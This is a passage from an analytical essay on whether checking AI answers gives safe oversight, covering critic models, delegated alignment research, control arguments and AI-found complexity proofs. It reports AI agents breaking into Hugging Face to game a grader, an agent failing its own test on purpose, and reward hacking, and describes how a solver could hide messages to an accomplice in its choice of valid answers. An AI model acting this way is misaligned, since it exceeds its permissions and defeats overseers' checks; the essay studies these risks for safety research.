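Many tasks are not easier to check than to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as adding them, and checking every fact in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem, and a good set of test cases quickly exposes a faulty program. But somebody had to solve the problem to write the key, and test cases cover only the inputs their author included.

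The law is a rule of thumb. Wei supports it by observing that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the evidence comes mostly from tasks that have those properties. Factoring a large number has all four but lacks the fifth, because a guess that is wrong by one digit does not bring the solver noticeably closer to the answer. Checking a guess takes almost no time, but training has no partial successes to build on.

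Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly generates candidate solutions, scores them automatically and improves the best ones. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side length one. A computer can quickly confirm that an arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon. This is enough for training, because it shows whether one arrangement is better than another, but as with the Swedish route, it doesn't show that no smaller hexagon would work.

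If Wei is right, AI systems will tend to surpass people first at tasks for which people have good tests, which helps the overseer. But training also rewards any trick that passes the test. According to Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early model trained with heavy reinforcement learning, was prone to getting programs to pass their tests without properly doing the job.

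### Confirming a flaw that another AI found

No reviewer can try a long program on every possible input. Leike proposes training a second AI, called a critic, to find faults, which people then confirm. Suppose a solver writes a program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. A reviewer tests it on 2000, 2023 and 2024 and gets the right result each time. The critic reports that the program is wrong about 1900, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. The reviewer can confirm this by running the program on 1900 and checking a calendar for that year.

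Three successful runs can't prove that the program is correct, because correctness is a claim about every input. One failure is enough to prove it wrong, and the critic has supplied one, the year 1900. The reviewer only has to check the example the critic found. If the critic falsely claims that the program fails on 1996, a single run will show that the claim is false. Most of the case for overseeing superhuman systems depends on this division of work, because the search for flaws can improve as AI improves while the human's part stays easy.

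In an online discussion with Leike and others, Christiano applied the same reasoning to ciphers. He had no doubt that recognising an attack on a cipher is easier than devising one, and that recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one. Another participant replied that designing AES, a widely used cipher, may have taken only about a tenth as much effort as learning which attacks a good cipher must withstand, and that nobody can prove AES secure even now. This reply doesn't undermine Christiano's claim about attacks, but it seems to weaken his claim about good ciphers. A critic who finds an attack can show it to a reviewer, but a cipher is secure only if no attack exists, and a reviewer can observe only that critics have failed to find one.

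The same problem arises with any critic that reports no flaws. The program may be correct, or the critic may have missed a flaw or concealed it. Leike concedes that flaws planted on purpose can be much harder to find than accidental ones. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden weakness in a model, and a reviewer who has never heard of this trick would overlook it. If reviewers suspect that code might attack the computer it runs on, they can't safely test it by running it. Leike accepts that rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding the flaw.

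His defence puts the burden of proof on the solver. Suppose a program works only if a certain number is prime, and the solver has a reliable hunch that it is but no evidence. The critic points out the missing evidence, and the reviewer rejects the program even if the hunch is right. People may lose a useful program and have to use slower code or do the task themselves, but they don't rely on a claim they can't check. This works well for primes, because a short certificate can prove that a number is prime. For a claim such as "this code contains no hidden flaw", there may be no short evidence, and a reviewer who applied the rule strictly would have to reject a lot of good code.

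In his talk, Leike extended the method to harder tasks through a series of levels, an approach he calls recursive reward modelling. Level one contains the tasks that people can judge unaided. They train an assistant on those tasks, and level two contains the tasks they can judge with its help. They then train an assistant on level-two tasks to help them judge level three, and so on.

The audience asked who would check the test case if proving that a bug exists takes a complicated one. Leike answered that another assistant would have to look for mistakes in it, and that people would have to divide up the work so that the checks are never circular. Asked about ideas that no level reaches, he agreed that there are probably many, but hoped that research within the levels would produce methods that also work outside them, just as mathematicians can prove facts about a class of problems without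 being able to solve every problem in it. One listener, who often hears physicists make incomprehensible claims about quantum gravity, described getting two of them to argue with each other, which is the idea behind the oversight method called debate.

Leike worried most that nobody knows how to tell which level a task belongs to. A system might be better at this than its overseers, and behave well only on the tasks they can judge. He suggested having people and their assistants re-examine some of the work in full, but called the problem a core open question. He found limited reassurance in human institutions, because he guessed that they judge work less well the higher its level. He also doubted that anyone has a good system for recognising sound economic policy.

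He also proposed a way to measure whether assistance helps. Researchers take a chatbot's answer and plant a subtle flaw in it. They then show each reviewer either the original or the altered version, with or without an AI assistant, and count how many reviewers find the flaw. Someone objected that the assistant might recognise signs of tampering instead of the flaw, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to avoid. In an early trial, AI-written critiques of summaries helped people find about 50% more flaws.

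### Delegating alignment research

Leike most wants to hand over alignment research. In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike (2022) argues that people may not have to solve the whole problem themselves. They need an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research, and they need to recognise its good ideas. He finds it much easier to tell whether an idea is promising than to come up with one, and wonders what the best of 1,000,000 ideas from a future model would look like. At ten minutes per idea, one person would need more than 80 years of full-time work to read them all, so AI would have to do most of the judging as well.

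A commenter in the Leike discussion illustrated the main objection with invented numbers. If 2^200 possible proposals would look promising to a human reviewer and 2^100 of them are correct, a promising-looking proposal picked at random has a 1 in 2^100 chance of being correct. Selecting more strictly for proposals that look promising does not improve the odds. The same problem arises whenever convincing mistakes far outnumber correct proposals. To avoid it, either the solver must be trying to get things right, or the reviewer needs a better test than whether a proposal looks promising.

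Christiano replied that an argument of this form would count equally against proposals written by people, and that the reviewer's skill must matter. He accepted that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the evaluation is short. But he expects good work to quickly become easier if the evaluation is long and includes well-informed critics, though how quickly depends on the kind of work.

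In response to such objections, Leike separated two versions of his claim. In the strong version, people working alone can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Rejecting good proposals matters less, since the AI can produce more. Leike thinks the strong version is unlikely to be true, though it might hold for the first systems that do useful research. In the weaker version, people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. He is fairly optimistic about the weaker version, so his case for alignment research depends on the AI that helps people evaluate proposals.

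Leike also argues that if people couldn't recognise good alignment research, the field would be in trouble even without AI, because they couldn't recognise it in each other's work either. This is less persuasive than it sounds. As another commenter suggested, reviewers may cope better with proposals from people who are trying to solve the problem than with proposals from a somewhat superhuman model optimising for the highest score. A reviewer can be useful to colleagues by catching most of their honest mistakes, but still be easy to deceive.

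Christiano places alignment research somewhere between fields such as mathematics, where recognising a good result is far easier than producing it, and fields where everything depends on complicated judgements. He thinks getting good alignment research out of early AI systems is about as important as doing the research by hand. But he thinks delegation could fail because AI systems might be better at causing trouble than at alignment, because people might be unable to tell what counts as progress, or because the problem might have no solution.

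Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, in *rohinmshah’s Shortform*, compares using AI for alignment research to hiring people more competent than oneself. An employer always risks hiring someone whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at judging it, and Shah thinks this risk is more severe with AI. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), proposes automating empirical research first, then using that research to help automate conceptual work, which is harder to evaluate.

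By January 2026 Leike was describing a more limited goal, in which people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. He says they will be able to understand its work because it is in their own field. The model can then work out how to align its successors, so people judge an equal and leave it to judge much smarter systems. Leike says that aligning systems whose actions people no longer understand is still an unsolved problem. He also reports that his team made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test and which he says include automated alignment research.

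He suggests several ways around this. Some parts of the research have measurable results. For example, one AI agent can try to provoke a model into bad behaviour while another model judges what happens. Where the work needs good taste in choosing questions, AI researchers could try many things, keep the most interesting findings and replicate them many times. A commenter on the post objects that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model, or closely related models, may all make the same mistake. Replication by such models would catch chance errors but not shared ones, and a critic that resembles the solver may miss the same flaws.

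## The view that checked answers do not give control

Critics of overseeing AI by checking its answers accept that a sound check catches false answers, but they don't think this makes it safe for an overseer to use a solver much more capable than itself. They think safety requires control, which is the ability to ensure that a system does only what its overseers accept, including when it is not answering a question. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 confirms a solver's factors of 8,051, but it shows nothing about what else the solver did while looking for them.

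People who hold this view give four arguments, and solving the problem one raises often leaves the others unsolved. First, a system acts while it works, and its overseers may be unable to undo those actions by the time they check the answer. Second, a check constrains only what it tests. Third, for most real tasks, nobody can write down everything a good answer must satisfy. Fourth, a failed check protects people only if somebody is able and willing to stop the system.

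### Actions before the check

Suppose the factoring solver has internet access and computes that it would finish sooner by using other people's computers. It breaks into a few thousand of them, finds the factors and submits its answer. The overseer multiplies the factors, gets the original number and accepts the answer. The check was sound, but it came too late to prevent the break-ins and could not have detected them.

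Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), some of the test problems were impossible, and the agents looked for ways to make an automated grader accept their answers anyway. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* includes an early account that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. In August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents had worked together on the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI scored them.

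By OpenAI's account, the models were running under reduced safeguards and took actions that did not fit the goals of their tasks, including getting into other organisations' systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. So the grader's verdict on the submitted answers made no difference to Hugging Face. Mother Jones also describes an agent that stalled, then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own test for the sake of the group. Anyone who looked only at that agent's result would have seen an ordinary failure.

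The agents believed they could fool this grader, so the incident is weak evidence about checks as strong as multiplication. A sound check might even have removed the apparent motive, because knowing exactly how an overseer multiplies two numbers doesn't help anyone pass off false factors. But it would not have removed other motives, such as getting more computing power or finding the true answer in somebody else's files.

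Yudkowsky takes the argument further in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He thinks a system much smarter than people could probably get them to do what it wants just by showing them its output. If so, reading the answer already puts the overseer at risk. This is hard to believe when the answer is two short numbers, which leave no room for persuasion, but more plausible when it is a forty-page argument for connecting the system to the internet.

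### Room for choice

A hospital asks a solver for next week's nursing rota. The overseer's program checks that every shift has enough staff and that nobody works two shifts in a row. If 2^20 rotas pass, a little over a million, the solver chooses which one the hospital gets. It then has 20 bits of choice, equivalent to 20 separate yes-or-no decisions. In general, if N answers pass a check, the solver is left with log₂ N bits of choice.

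If about a million rotas pass the program's checks, the solver can choose among them by any criterion the program doesn't test. If one in a thousand leaves a particular ward with only inexperienced staff on Saturday night, the solver has about a thousand such rotas to pick from. It could also use its choice of rota to send messages to an accomplice who knows its code. There are 456,976 four-letter strings, so it could assign a different rota to each one. At about 20 bits per rota, 52 weekly rotas would carry about 1,040 bits over a year, or 130 characters of plain text.

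How much choice the solver has depends little on how hard the problem is. If the overseer asks for the two prime factors of 8,051 with the smaller one first, only one answer passes, so the solver has no choice. The 3-SAT instance with four variables had six solutions, which leaves about 2.6 bits of choice. Writing a computer program usually leaves far more. If there are 200 places in the code where either of two versions would pass the tests, the solver has 200 bits.

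The overseer can reduce the solver's freedom to choose among valid rotas by adding conditions. Each condition that half of the remaining rotas meet removes one bit of choice, so 20 such conditions, picked at random, would leave about one rota. But the solver could then report that no rota meets them all, and the overseer would have no quick way to check that claim. Asking for the alphabetically first rota that passes has the same problem, because someone would have to confirm that no earlier one passes.

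This argument matters only if the solver has aims of its own that lead it to prefer some passing answers to others. Its importance then depends on how much harm an answer can do while still passing the check. A malicious rota could do some harm, but a malicious program for the hospital's drug pumps could do much more.

### Requirements that nobody can write down

An overseer can test for additional properties only if it knows what they are. Wentworth doubts that people usually know this, and thinks Christiano is too confident that they can tell good work from bad. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he attributes most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to this difference.

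Wentworth draws his evidence from the objects in his house. He expects that if he picked one at random, such as his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he would usually find a flaw that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Because buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to remove them. He and Christiano had already argued at length about portable air conditioners with a single hose. These blow air from the room outdoors, which draws warm air in from outside, but a buyer who feels the cold air coming out may never think about that. Wentworth also mentions the many times his neck became sore at a desk. He realised only after some investigation that the position of the screen made him hold his neck at an awkward angle.

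He expects alignment research that people delegate to AI to go wrong in the same way. It will look fine but have faults that nobody knew to look for. He thinks there is almost no chance that Christiano is right about verification, but a real chance that delegating most alignment work succeeds anyway.

Several commenters were unconvinced. One pointed out that he could tell that a bottle was watertight and that a pepper grinder ground pepper without being able to make either. Wentworth replied that every product has some properties that are easy to verify, but that these seldom include all the important ones. Another commenter had the opposite experience when he researched popular products, mostly finding good features he hadn't noticed. Wentworth says his view is testable, but that testing it would take deep research into many different things. Neither side has done that research.

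Someone else asked whether Wentworth believed that P ≠ NP, and whether AI would be solving problems outside NP. One answer was that most real-world problems are outside NP. The main example was choosing the refrigerator that best fits a buyer's long-term values. Nobody can write a formula that is true only of that refrigerator. A machine-checked proof that one model is the best wouldn't help either, because the buyer would still have to judge whether the proof's assumptions about those values were correct.

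A further reply objected to the word "problem". In complexity theory, a problem is a precisely stated task, however hard. One example is counting all the assignments that satisfy a formula. Most theorists believe that the count has no short certificate, but anyone can describe a slow way to find it, which is to try every assignment and keep a tally. Nobody can describe even a slow method for choosing the refrigerator. If somebody could write down a function that scored refrigerators correctly, the task would be easy, because the buyer could score every model in the shop and take the highest. The reply is right that choosing a refrigerator is not a hard problem in the technical sense, but this also means that theorems about NP give no reason to expect the choice to be easy to check.

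A second example in the comments was a contractor who delivers a large piece of code. The customer wants to know that it works as intended and has no security holes. Software can prove such things, but specifying the customer's intent in its language would take at least as much work as writing the code, and a security expert would distrust the assumptions behind the proof. One reader added that people who write their own code can use methods they understand, while reviewers have to deal with whatever they are sent. Another thought a good reviewer would reject anything too hard to follow, so the danger is code that the reviewer wrongly feels sure about. He expected such cases to be rare and thought a system that tolerates errors could survive them.

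Sometimes even the outcome doesn't reveal whether a piece of work was good. One commenter proposed a case in which a hundred people each make one part of a product that works only if every part does. If the product fails, the commenter asked, how could the maker of one connector know whether he had done his job? If each part independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, the product fails about 63% of the time, and a failure raises the chance that this particular connector was faulty only from 1% to 1.6%.

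Rohin Shah objected that Wentworth had attacked the wrong claim. Shah and Christiano say that verifying is *easier* than generating, which can be true even if verifying is hard. A refrigerator with hidden flaws is evidence against this claim only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaws. Christiano did not join the discussion, but another commenter said that he doesn't think verification is easy in general, and that he treats hiring as difficult because it is hard to tell whether someone is good at a job.

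Shah is right that delegating saves effort when checking takes less effort than doing the work. But whether the delegated work is safe to use depends on how many bad answers get through, and a check that takes far less effort than the work can still miss the one that matters. Wentworth made a similar point when a commenter accused him of moving from "some properties are hard to verify" to "all the important ones are". He answered that one hard-to-verify property is enough if people's survival depends on the system having it. His candidates include whether the system is strategically deceiving people, whether it builds another AI, and whether its concepts of "human" and "dead" carry over to new situations as ours do.

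### Plans that people cannot judge by reading

Yudkowsky's version of the argument concerns plans rather than products. In the MIRI essay, he discusses "pivotal acts", actions big enough to stop the next AI project from destroying the world. He argues that if people can't already carry out such an act, an AI's plan for one must rely on something the AI has worked out and they haven't. Before anyone sees the result, the plan's effects also pass through a real world that nobody fully understands. He concludes that people can't tell by inspecting the plan whether its consequences will be good. They could foresee all of its effects only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that domain, since they couldn't do so even for a plan from a hostile human of equal intelligence.

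He compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. Even with a correct drawing, that person wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody had yet discovered.

The comparison leaves out that the person could build the machine, switch it on and feel the cold air. Many effects that nobody can predict from a plan are easy to observe afterwards, but side effects are harder to observe. Households with early refrigerators knew that their food stayed cold, but chemists did not work out that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer until 1974, more than forty years after manufacturers adopted these gases as refrigerants. Trying a plan out is therefore a reasonable test if its worst effects appear quickly and people can reverse them, but Yudkowsky's pivotal acts meet neither condition.

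In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano instead predicts that early AI systems will train on smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine what they learned to work on large projects, with many people involved at first. He thinks their speed and low cost will transform the world well before they understand much of it better than people do. He also thinks they will probably be at least as good at research as at manipulation, because developers will train them mainly for research.

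The two men disagree less about what happens later. Christiano lists difficulties that his own organisation has described, including that an AI might tamper with the instruments people rely on in ways so unfamiliar that people couldn't recognise the tampering even after studying the proposed actions for a very long time. So they disagree largely about whether AI can do enough useful and checkable work before it can do this.

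### Someone who will stop

The case for oversight by checking assumes that the overseer acts only on answers that pass, which people under commercial or military pressure may not do. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one participant argued that checks can be useful without catching every kind of deception, because a company that keeps finding deceptive systems can change its training, or stop producing them until it understands the problem better. Another participant thought an AI company would more likely than not be willing to deploy many such systems.

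Wentworth's remarks about products fit the second view. He suspects that the engineers who design flawed goods often know about the flaws. Most of the software engineers he knows at large technology companies readily explain what is wrong with their own software and which incentives keep it that way. In such cases the organisation ships the product even though someone has noticed the fault.

Even if a company refuses to run a dangerous system, it has no control over other companies' systems. Yudkowsky imagines that researchers at DeepMind look inside a system, discover that it is planning to kill everyone and refuse to run it, but Facebook's researchers run their own system two years later. He adds that detecting such a plan doesn't tell anyone how to build an equally powerful system without one.

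The aftermath of the July break-in gives some support to both sides. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI slowed some of its research and strengthened its security and monitoring, so a visible failure did change what the company did. But The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents at all the major AI companies, and was still asking them to log such cases systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by outsiders. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation, wrote that she was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late.

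### Yampolskiy's case against any control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks stronger checks and more willing companies would not solve the problem. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) concludes that humanity cannot "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He says AI can become safer but never completely safe, and he does not accept partial safety when the survival of humanity is at stake.

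He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger says "Please stop the car!":

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
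| Delegated | Waits for no command, and stops at a gym because the passenger could do with some exercise |

Each step down the table reduces both the risk that the car will misunderstand an order and how much the passenger decides. At the top, the car carries out even contradictory or malicious orders, and at the bottom it is in charge. Yampolskiy concludes that no option offers both control and safety.

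This argument proves less than he wants, because it counts every harm that people order as a failure of control. By that standard, nobody can control a car either, since its driver can steer it into a crowd. Most overseers want something like the second row, and the dilemma is no reason to think they can't have it.

He also argues from the worst case, analysing only a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he thinks solving the hardest version would solve the easier ones and people will eventually have to face it. He agrees that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable, and leaves the cases in between for later work. A worst-case result doesn't show whether those cases are controllable, just as a problem's being NP-hard doesn't show that every instance of it is hard. Partial safety also matters, even with human survival at stake, since a one-in-a-million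 chance of disaster is far better than one in ten.

Yampolskiy quotes another author's argument that the "global" control problem has no solution, even if somebody proves an advanced AI program safe. Anyone who gets a copy can remove the safety features and distribute the result, and someone else may independently build an equally capable program that never had any. The author presents this as a theorem, but it is an observation that a proof about one program doesn't cover other programs. The argument also assumes that nobody can stop people from copying, altering and releasing such programs, which is a question about security and law.

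Yampolskiy fairly objects that nobody had published a rigorous argument that control is possible even in principle. But he also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. Yampolskiy's own support for such a claim consists largely of other people's opinions and appeals to undecidability, whose bearing on safety is a separate question.

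### Keeping to narrow questions

Defenders of checking can answer much of this by restricting what the solver does. One of Wentworth's commenters suggested that an overseer who suspects a solver is hostile would give it only tasks whose results are particularly easy to verify. The overseer could also deny the solver any means of acting on the world, and accept only answers for which people can write down the full requirements.

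A solver meets all these conditions if it runs on a disconnected computer and may return only two prime factors, the smaller first. It has no choice among correct answers, and what counts as correct is fully specified, so the arguments about choice and unwritten requirements do not apply to this kind of use. An overseer who rejects the answer loses only the factors.

The argument about actions still has some force, because the disconnection has to work. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that restricted environments, off switches and tripwires are temporary measures at best. OpenAI's agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they got it by exploiting weaknesses in shared infrastructure. That a computer has no way out is a universal claim about a complicated machine, so one overlooked flaw refutes it. A computer with no network hardware confines a system much better than a restricted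 account on a shared computer does, but it is also less useful.

The main objection to narrow use is that agents are valuable because they act. Some questions about them also can't be answered unless they act. For example, a company that wants to know whether a system can break into computers has to let it try, at least against practice targets. Wentworth argues that work with easily checked results is also easy to delegate, which leaves the hard-to-check properties as the bottleneck. Yudkowsky makes the strongest claim, that there is no output people could check and then use to save the world.

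One commenter hoped that alignment might turn out to be work whose answers people can check. He would happily oversee a team of AIs trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and he thought a large part of alignment might consist of finding the right mathematical formalism and proving things about it. An engineer with 45 years' experience hoped so too, but said that his designs hardly ever behaved as he expected in the real world. Some needed quick repairs and others he had to abandon, and he did not think that aligning a superintelligence would allow for either. Another reader listed technologies whose failings became clear only after huge development efforts, including zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil.

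Restricting AI systems to narrow uses can also harm safety. Shah considers a case in which AI progress continues whatever people decide, and they have systems twice as smart as themselves and must soon align ones four times as smart. If the present systems are trustworthy, refusing their help with open-ended research makes the next step harder. If they aren't, people have already failed at the easier task of aligning them, and Shah doubts that more research by humans alone would change much. An overseer who accepts only factors and proofs doesn't have to find out whether the present systems are trustworthy, but must align the next generation without any other help from them.

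## Whether the hardness is really there

The claim that hard problems limit every machine and the proposal to contain AI behind barriers like those of cryptography both assume that problems nobody can solve quickly today will stay that way. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced evidence for and against this assumption. They refuted the most widely used hypothesis about how hard 3-SAT is, then proved that certain algebraic calculations are as hard as theorists had believed.

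### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves 3-SAT, but an algorithm could still solve it in about 2^√n steps for n variables, which is only 1,024 steps for 100 variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger hypothesis that rules this out. Their hypothesis, as stated in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), is that there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in O(2^(εn)) steps. If so, every algorithm's worst-case running time grows at least as fast as the powers of some fixed number above 1, perhaps 1.3 or 1.0001.

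Journalists have sometimes made the hypothesis sound stronger than it is. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes it as the claim that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. But people already had much faster methods for 3-SAT when Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the hypothesis.

The best of these build on an algorithm that Paturi and three colleagues published in 1998. It takes the variables in random order. If the conditions already force a variable's value, the algorithm uses that value, and otherwise it picks one at random. Most runs fail, so a program repeats the procedure until one succeeds. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026), the record in August 2026 was O(1.307032^n). Ignoring smaller factors, that is about 4 × 10^11 steps for 100 variables. A machine that performs a trillion steps a second would need less than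 half a second, compared with 40 billion years to try every assignment. With 200 variables, the same machine would need about 5,700 years.

Since 2005, each improvement had changed the record only in the fourth decimal place or later, and the July 2026 improvement changed the eighth. This slow progress was some evidence for the hypothesis, though Ryan Williams of MIT had long publicly doubted it.

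### The refutation

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof by one of its models that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Anthropic announced its own refutation a few hours later. Both models had found their proofs on 16 October, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Brunner and colleagues give the running time of the new algorithms as

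2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

This is subexponential, meaning here that the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows. For any base above 1, even 1.000001, the new algorithms take fewer steps than that base raised to the power n once n is large enough, so they contradict the hypothesis. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. Ignoring constants and the log log factor, and using base-2 logarithms, the exponent is n/4 for a formula with 65,536 variables. It falls to n/100 only at 2^10,000 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

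The algorithms count the satisfying assignments, which also tells them whether there are any. A formula with two conditions shows how counting can avoid listing assignments:

1. A is true, or B is true.
2. B is false, or C is true.

The conditions share only the variable B. If B is true, the first condition allows both values of A and the second allows one value of C, giving 2 × 1 = 2 assignments. If B is false, the first allows one value of A and the second allows both values of C, giving 1 × 2 = 2. The total is four, and we only had to consider two values of B instead of eight assignments.

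Anthropic's algorithm turns a large formula into a sum of this kind with many tables, where every two tables share some bits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains how the algorithm evaluates the sum. Tables must agree on the bits they share, and the algorithm rewrites the tests for agreement as a sum of simpler terms, some added and some subtracted. Each term takes little computation to evaluate if the algorithm takes the tables in an order that suits that term. The algorithm then merges groups of tables and repeats the process on the merged tables.

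Each level of this process squares the number of tables and multiplies the exponent by 1/√2, or about 0.71. If we ignore constants and start from two tables, four levels produce 65,536 tables and reduce the exponent to a quarter of its original value. In general, using K tables divides the exponent by √log₂ K, which explains the square root in the running time.

The constants are so large that nobody can use either algorithm. For general 3-SAT, Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's algorithm starts to beat the best earlier methods at about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables. His improvements lower this to 2^(8.6 × 10^9), a number with about 2.6 billion digits. He also proves that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables. OpenAI's main algorithm is outside that class, but it tries every assignment unless there are at least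 2^(1.09 × 10^10) variables. A usable version would therefore need a new idea as well as better engineering.

The success of SAT solvers never depended on the hypothesis, but some practical instances still take them exponential time, according to lecture notes from CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory.

OpenAI and Anthropic both checked their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Root.cz reports that the version of OpenAI's theorem that Lean confirmed has a slightly weaker time bound than the paper's but still refutes the hypothesis. In late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass put forward another argument against the hypothesis, according to Eurasia Review.

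### What survives

Anthropic estimated that more than 800 published papers had relied on the hypothesis, and WIRED called decades of research "irrelevant" in a headline. Brunner and colleagues show that most of these results need only a small change. The researchers return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt's 1990 conjecture that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^0.99) steps, or with any other fixed power of L below 1 in the exponent. The new algorithms do not contradict this conjecture, because n/√log n eventually exceeds n^0.99.

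One example is planar 3-SAT, in which the links between variables and conditions can be drawn without crossing. A known reduction turns an ordinary formula of size s into a planar one of size about s². An algorithm that took 2^(N^0.49) steps on planar formulas of size N would therefore solve the ordinary formula in about 2^(s^0.98) steps, which would contradict the older conjecture. Some precision is lost, because the conjecture doesn't distinguish between running times whose exponents differ only by a logarithmic factor.

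Brunner and colleagues also list weaker hypotheses to fall back on if this one fails, and the last possibility they consider is P = NP. The new algorithms are far too slow to show that. Written as a power of 2, a polynomial running time has an exponent proportional to log n, while the new algorithms have an exponent almost proportional to n.

In the interview The Standard published, Paturi said that he was surprised but that the research built around the hypothesis would not simply disappear. Williams felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have much preferred the discovery to come from a person who could explain their thinking. He expected AI to do much or most of the solving from now on, leaving people to verify and explain, at least "until next year". He also said almost nobody outside the field would notice immediate consequences. The three are helping to organise an independent review of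 the proofs.

The result is a reason to be cautious about the kind of evidence behind the claim that hardness limits machines. Adams had argued that results about hardness cover every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet. This is true of theorems, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was a conjecture about every algorithm, and AI systems disproved it by finding algorithms that nobody had thought of. However, the discovery has not made any real 3-SAT instance easier to solve.

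### A calculation that is provably hard

On 23 November Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. OpenAI published a different proof about six hours later. Both companies checked their proofs in Lean. The conjecture is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and concerns arithmetic circuits, which are fixed sequences of additions and multiplications that start from variables and constants. VP contains, roughly, the polynomials that circuits of polynomial size can compute. VNP contains polynomials that are sums of up to exponentially many terms, each easy to compute by itself.

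The standard example compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that for a 13 × 13 table, both expressions contain more than six billion products. The determinant is still easy to compute because a method called elimination uses the minus signs to cancel most of the work. Elimination needs fewer than 2,000 arithmetic steps for this table. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

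kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* reports that Anthropic's proof also covers a polynomial that adds up all the round trips through a set of towns, in any number system. This matters because in a system where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

It is a theorem that the permanent has no polynomial-size arithmetic circuit, whereas it is only a belief that 3-SAT has no fast algorithm. No machine, however intelligent, will find such a circuit for the permanent, but it may not need one. Suppose the rows of a table stand for workers and the columns for jobs, with a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere. The permanent is then the number of ways to give every worker a different job. An employer usually needs only one such way, and fast algorithms for finding one have existed for decades.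 In 2004, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published a polynomial-time randomized method for estimating the number.

The worker example also shows one reason the result doesn't settle P versus NP. In an NP problem, the question is whether at least one solution exists, and that can be easy to answer even if adding up all the solutions is hard. Another reason is that an arithmetic circuit can only add and multiply, whereas a computer program can also read a number's digits and use them to determine its next step.

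Varun Kanade of Oxford says in РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* that the result may bring researchers closer to settling P versus NP, but that they will probably need new approaches. Fortnow predicted on the Computational Complexity blog that no proof would come in his lifetime, partly because a "huge chasm" separated the problems AI had solved from the Clay Institute's Millennium problems, which include P versus NP. AI systems have since proved the algebraic counterpart of one of the Millennium problems, which weakens that argument, but his point that a proof must exclude infinitely many strange algorithms still stands.

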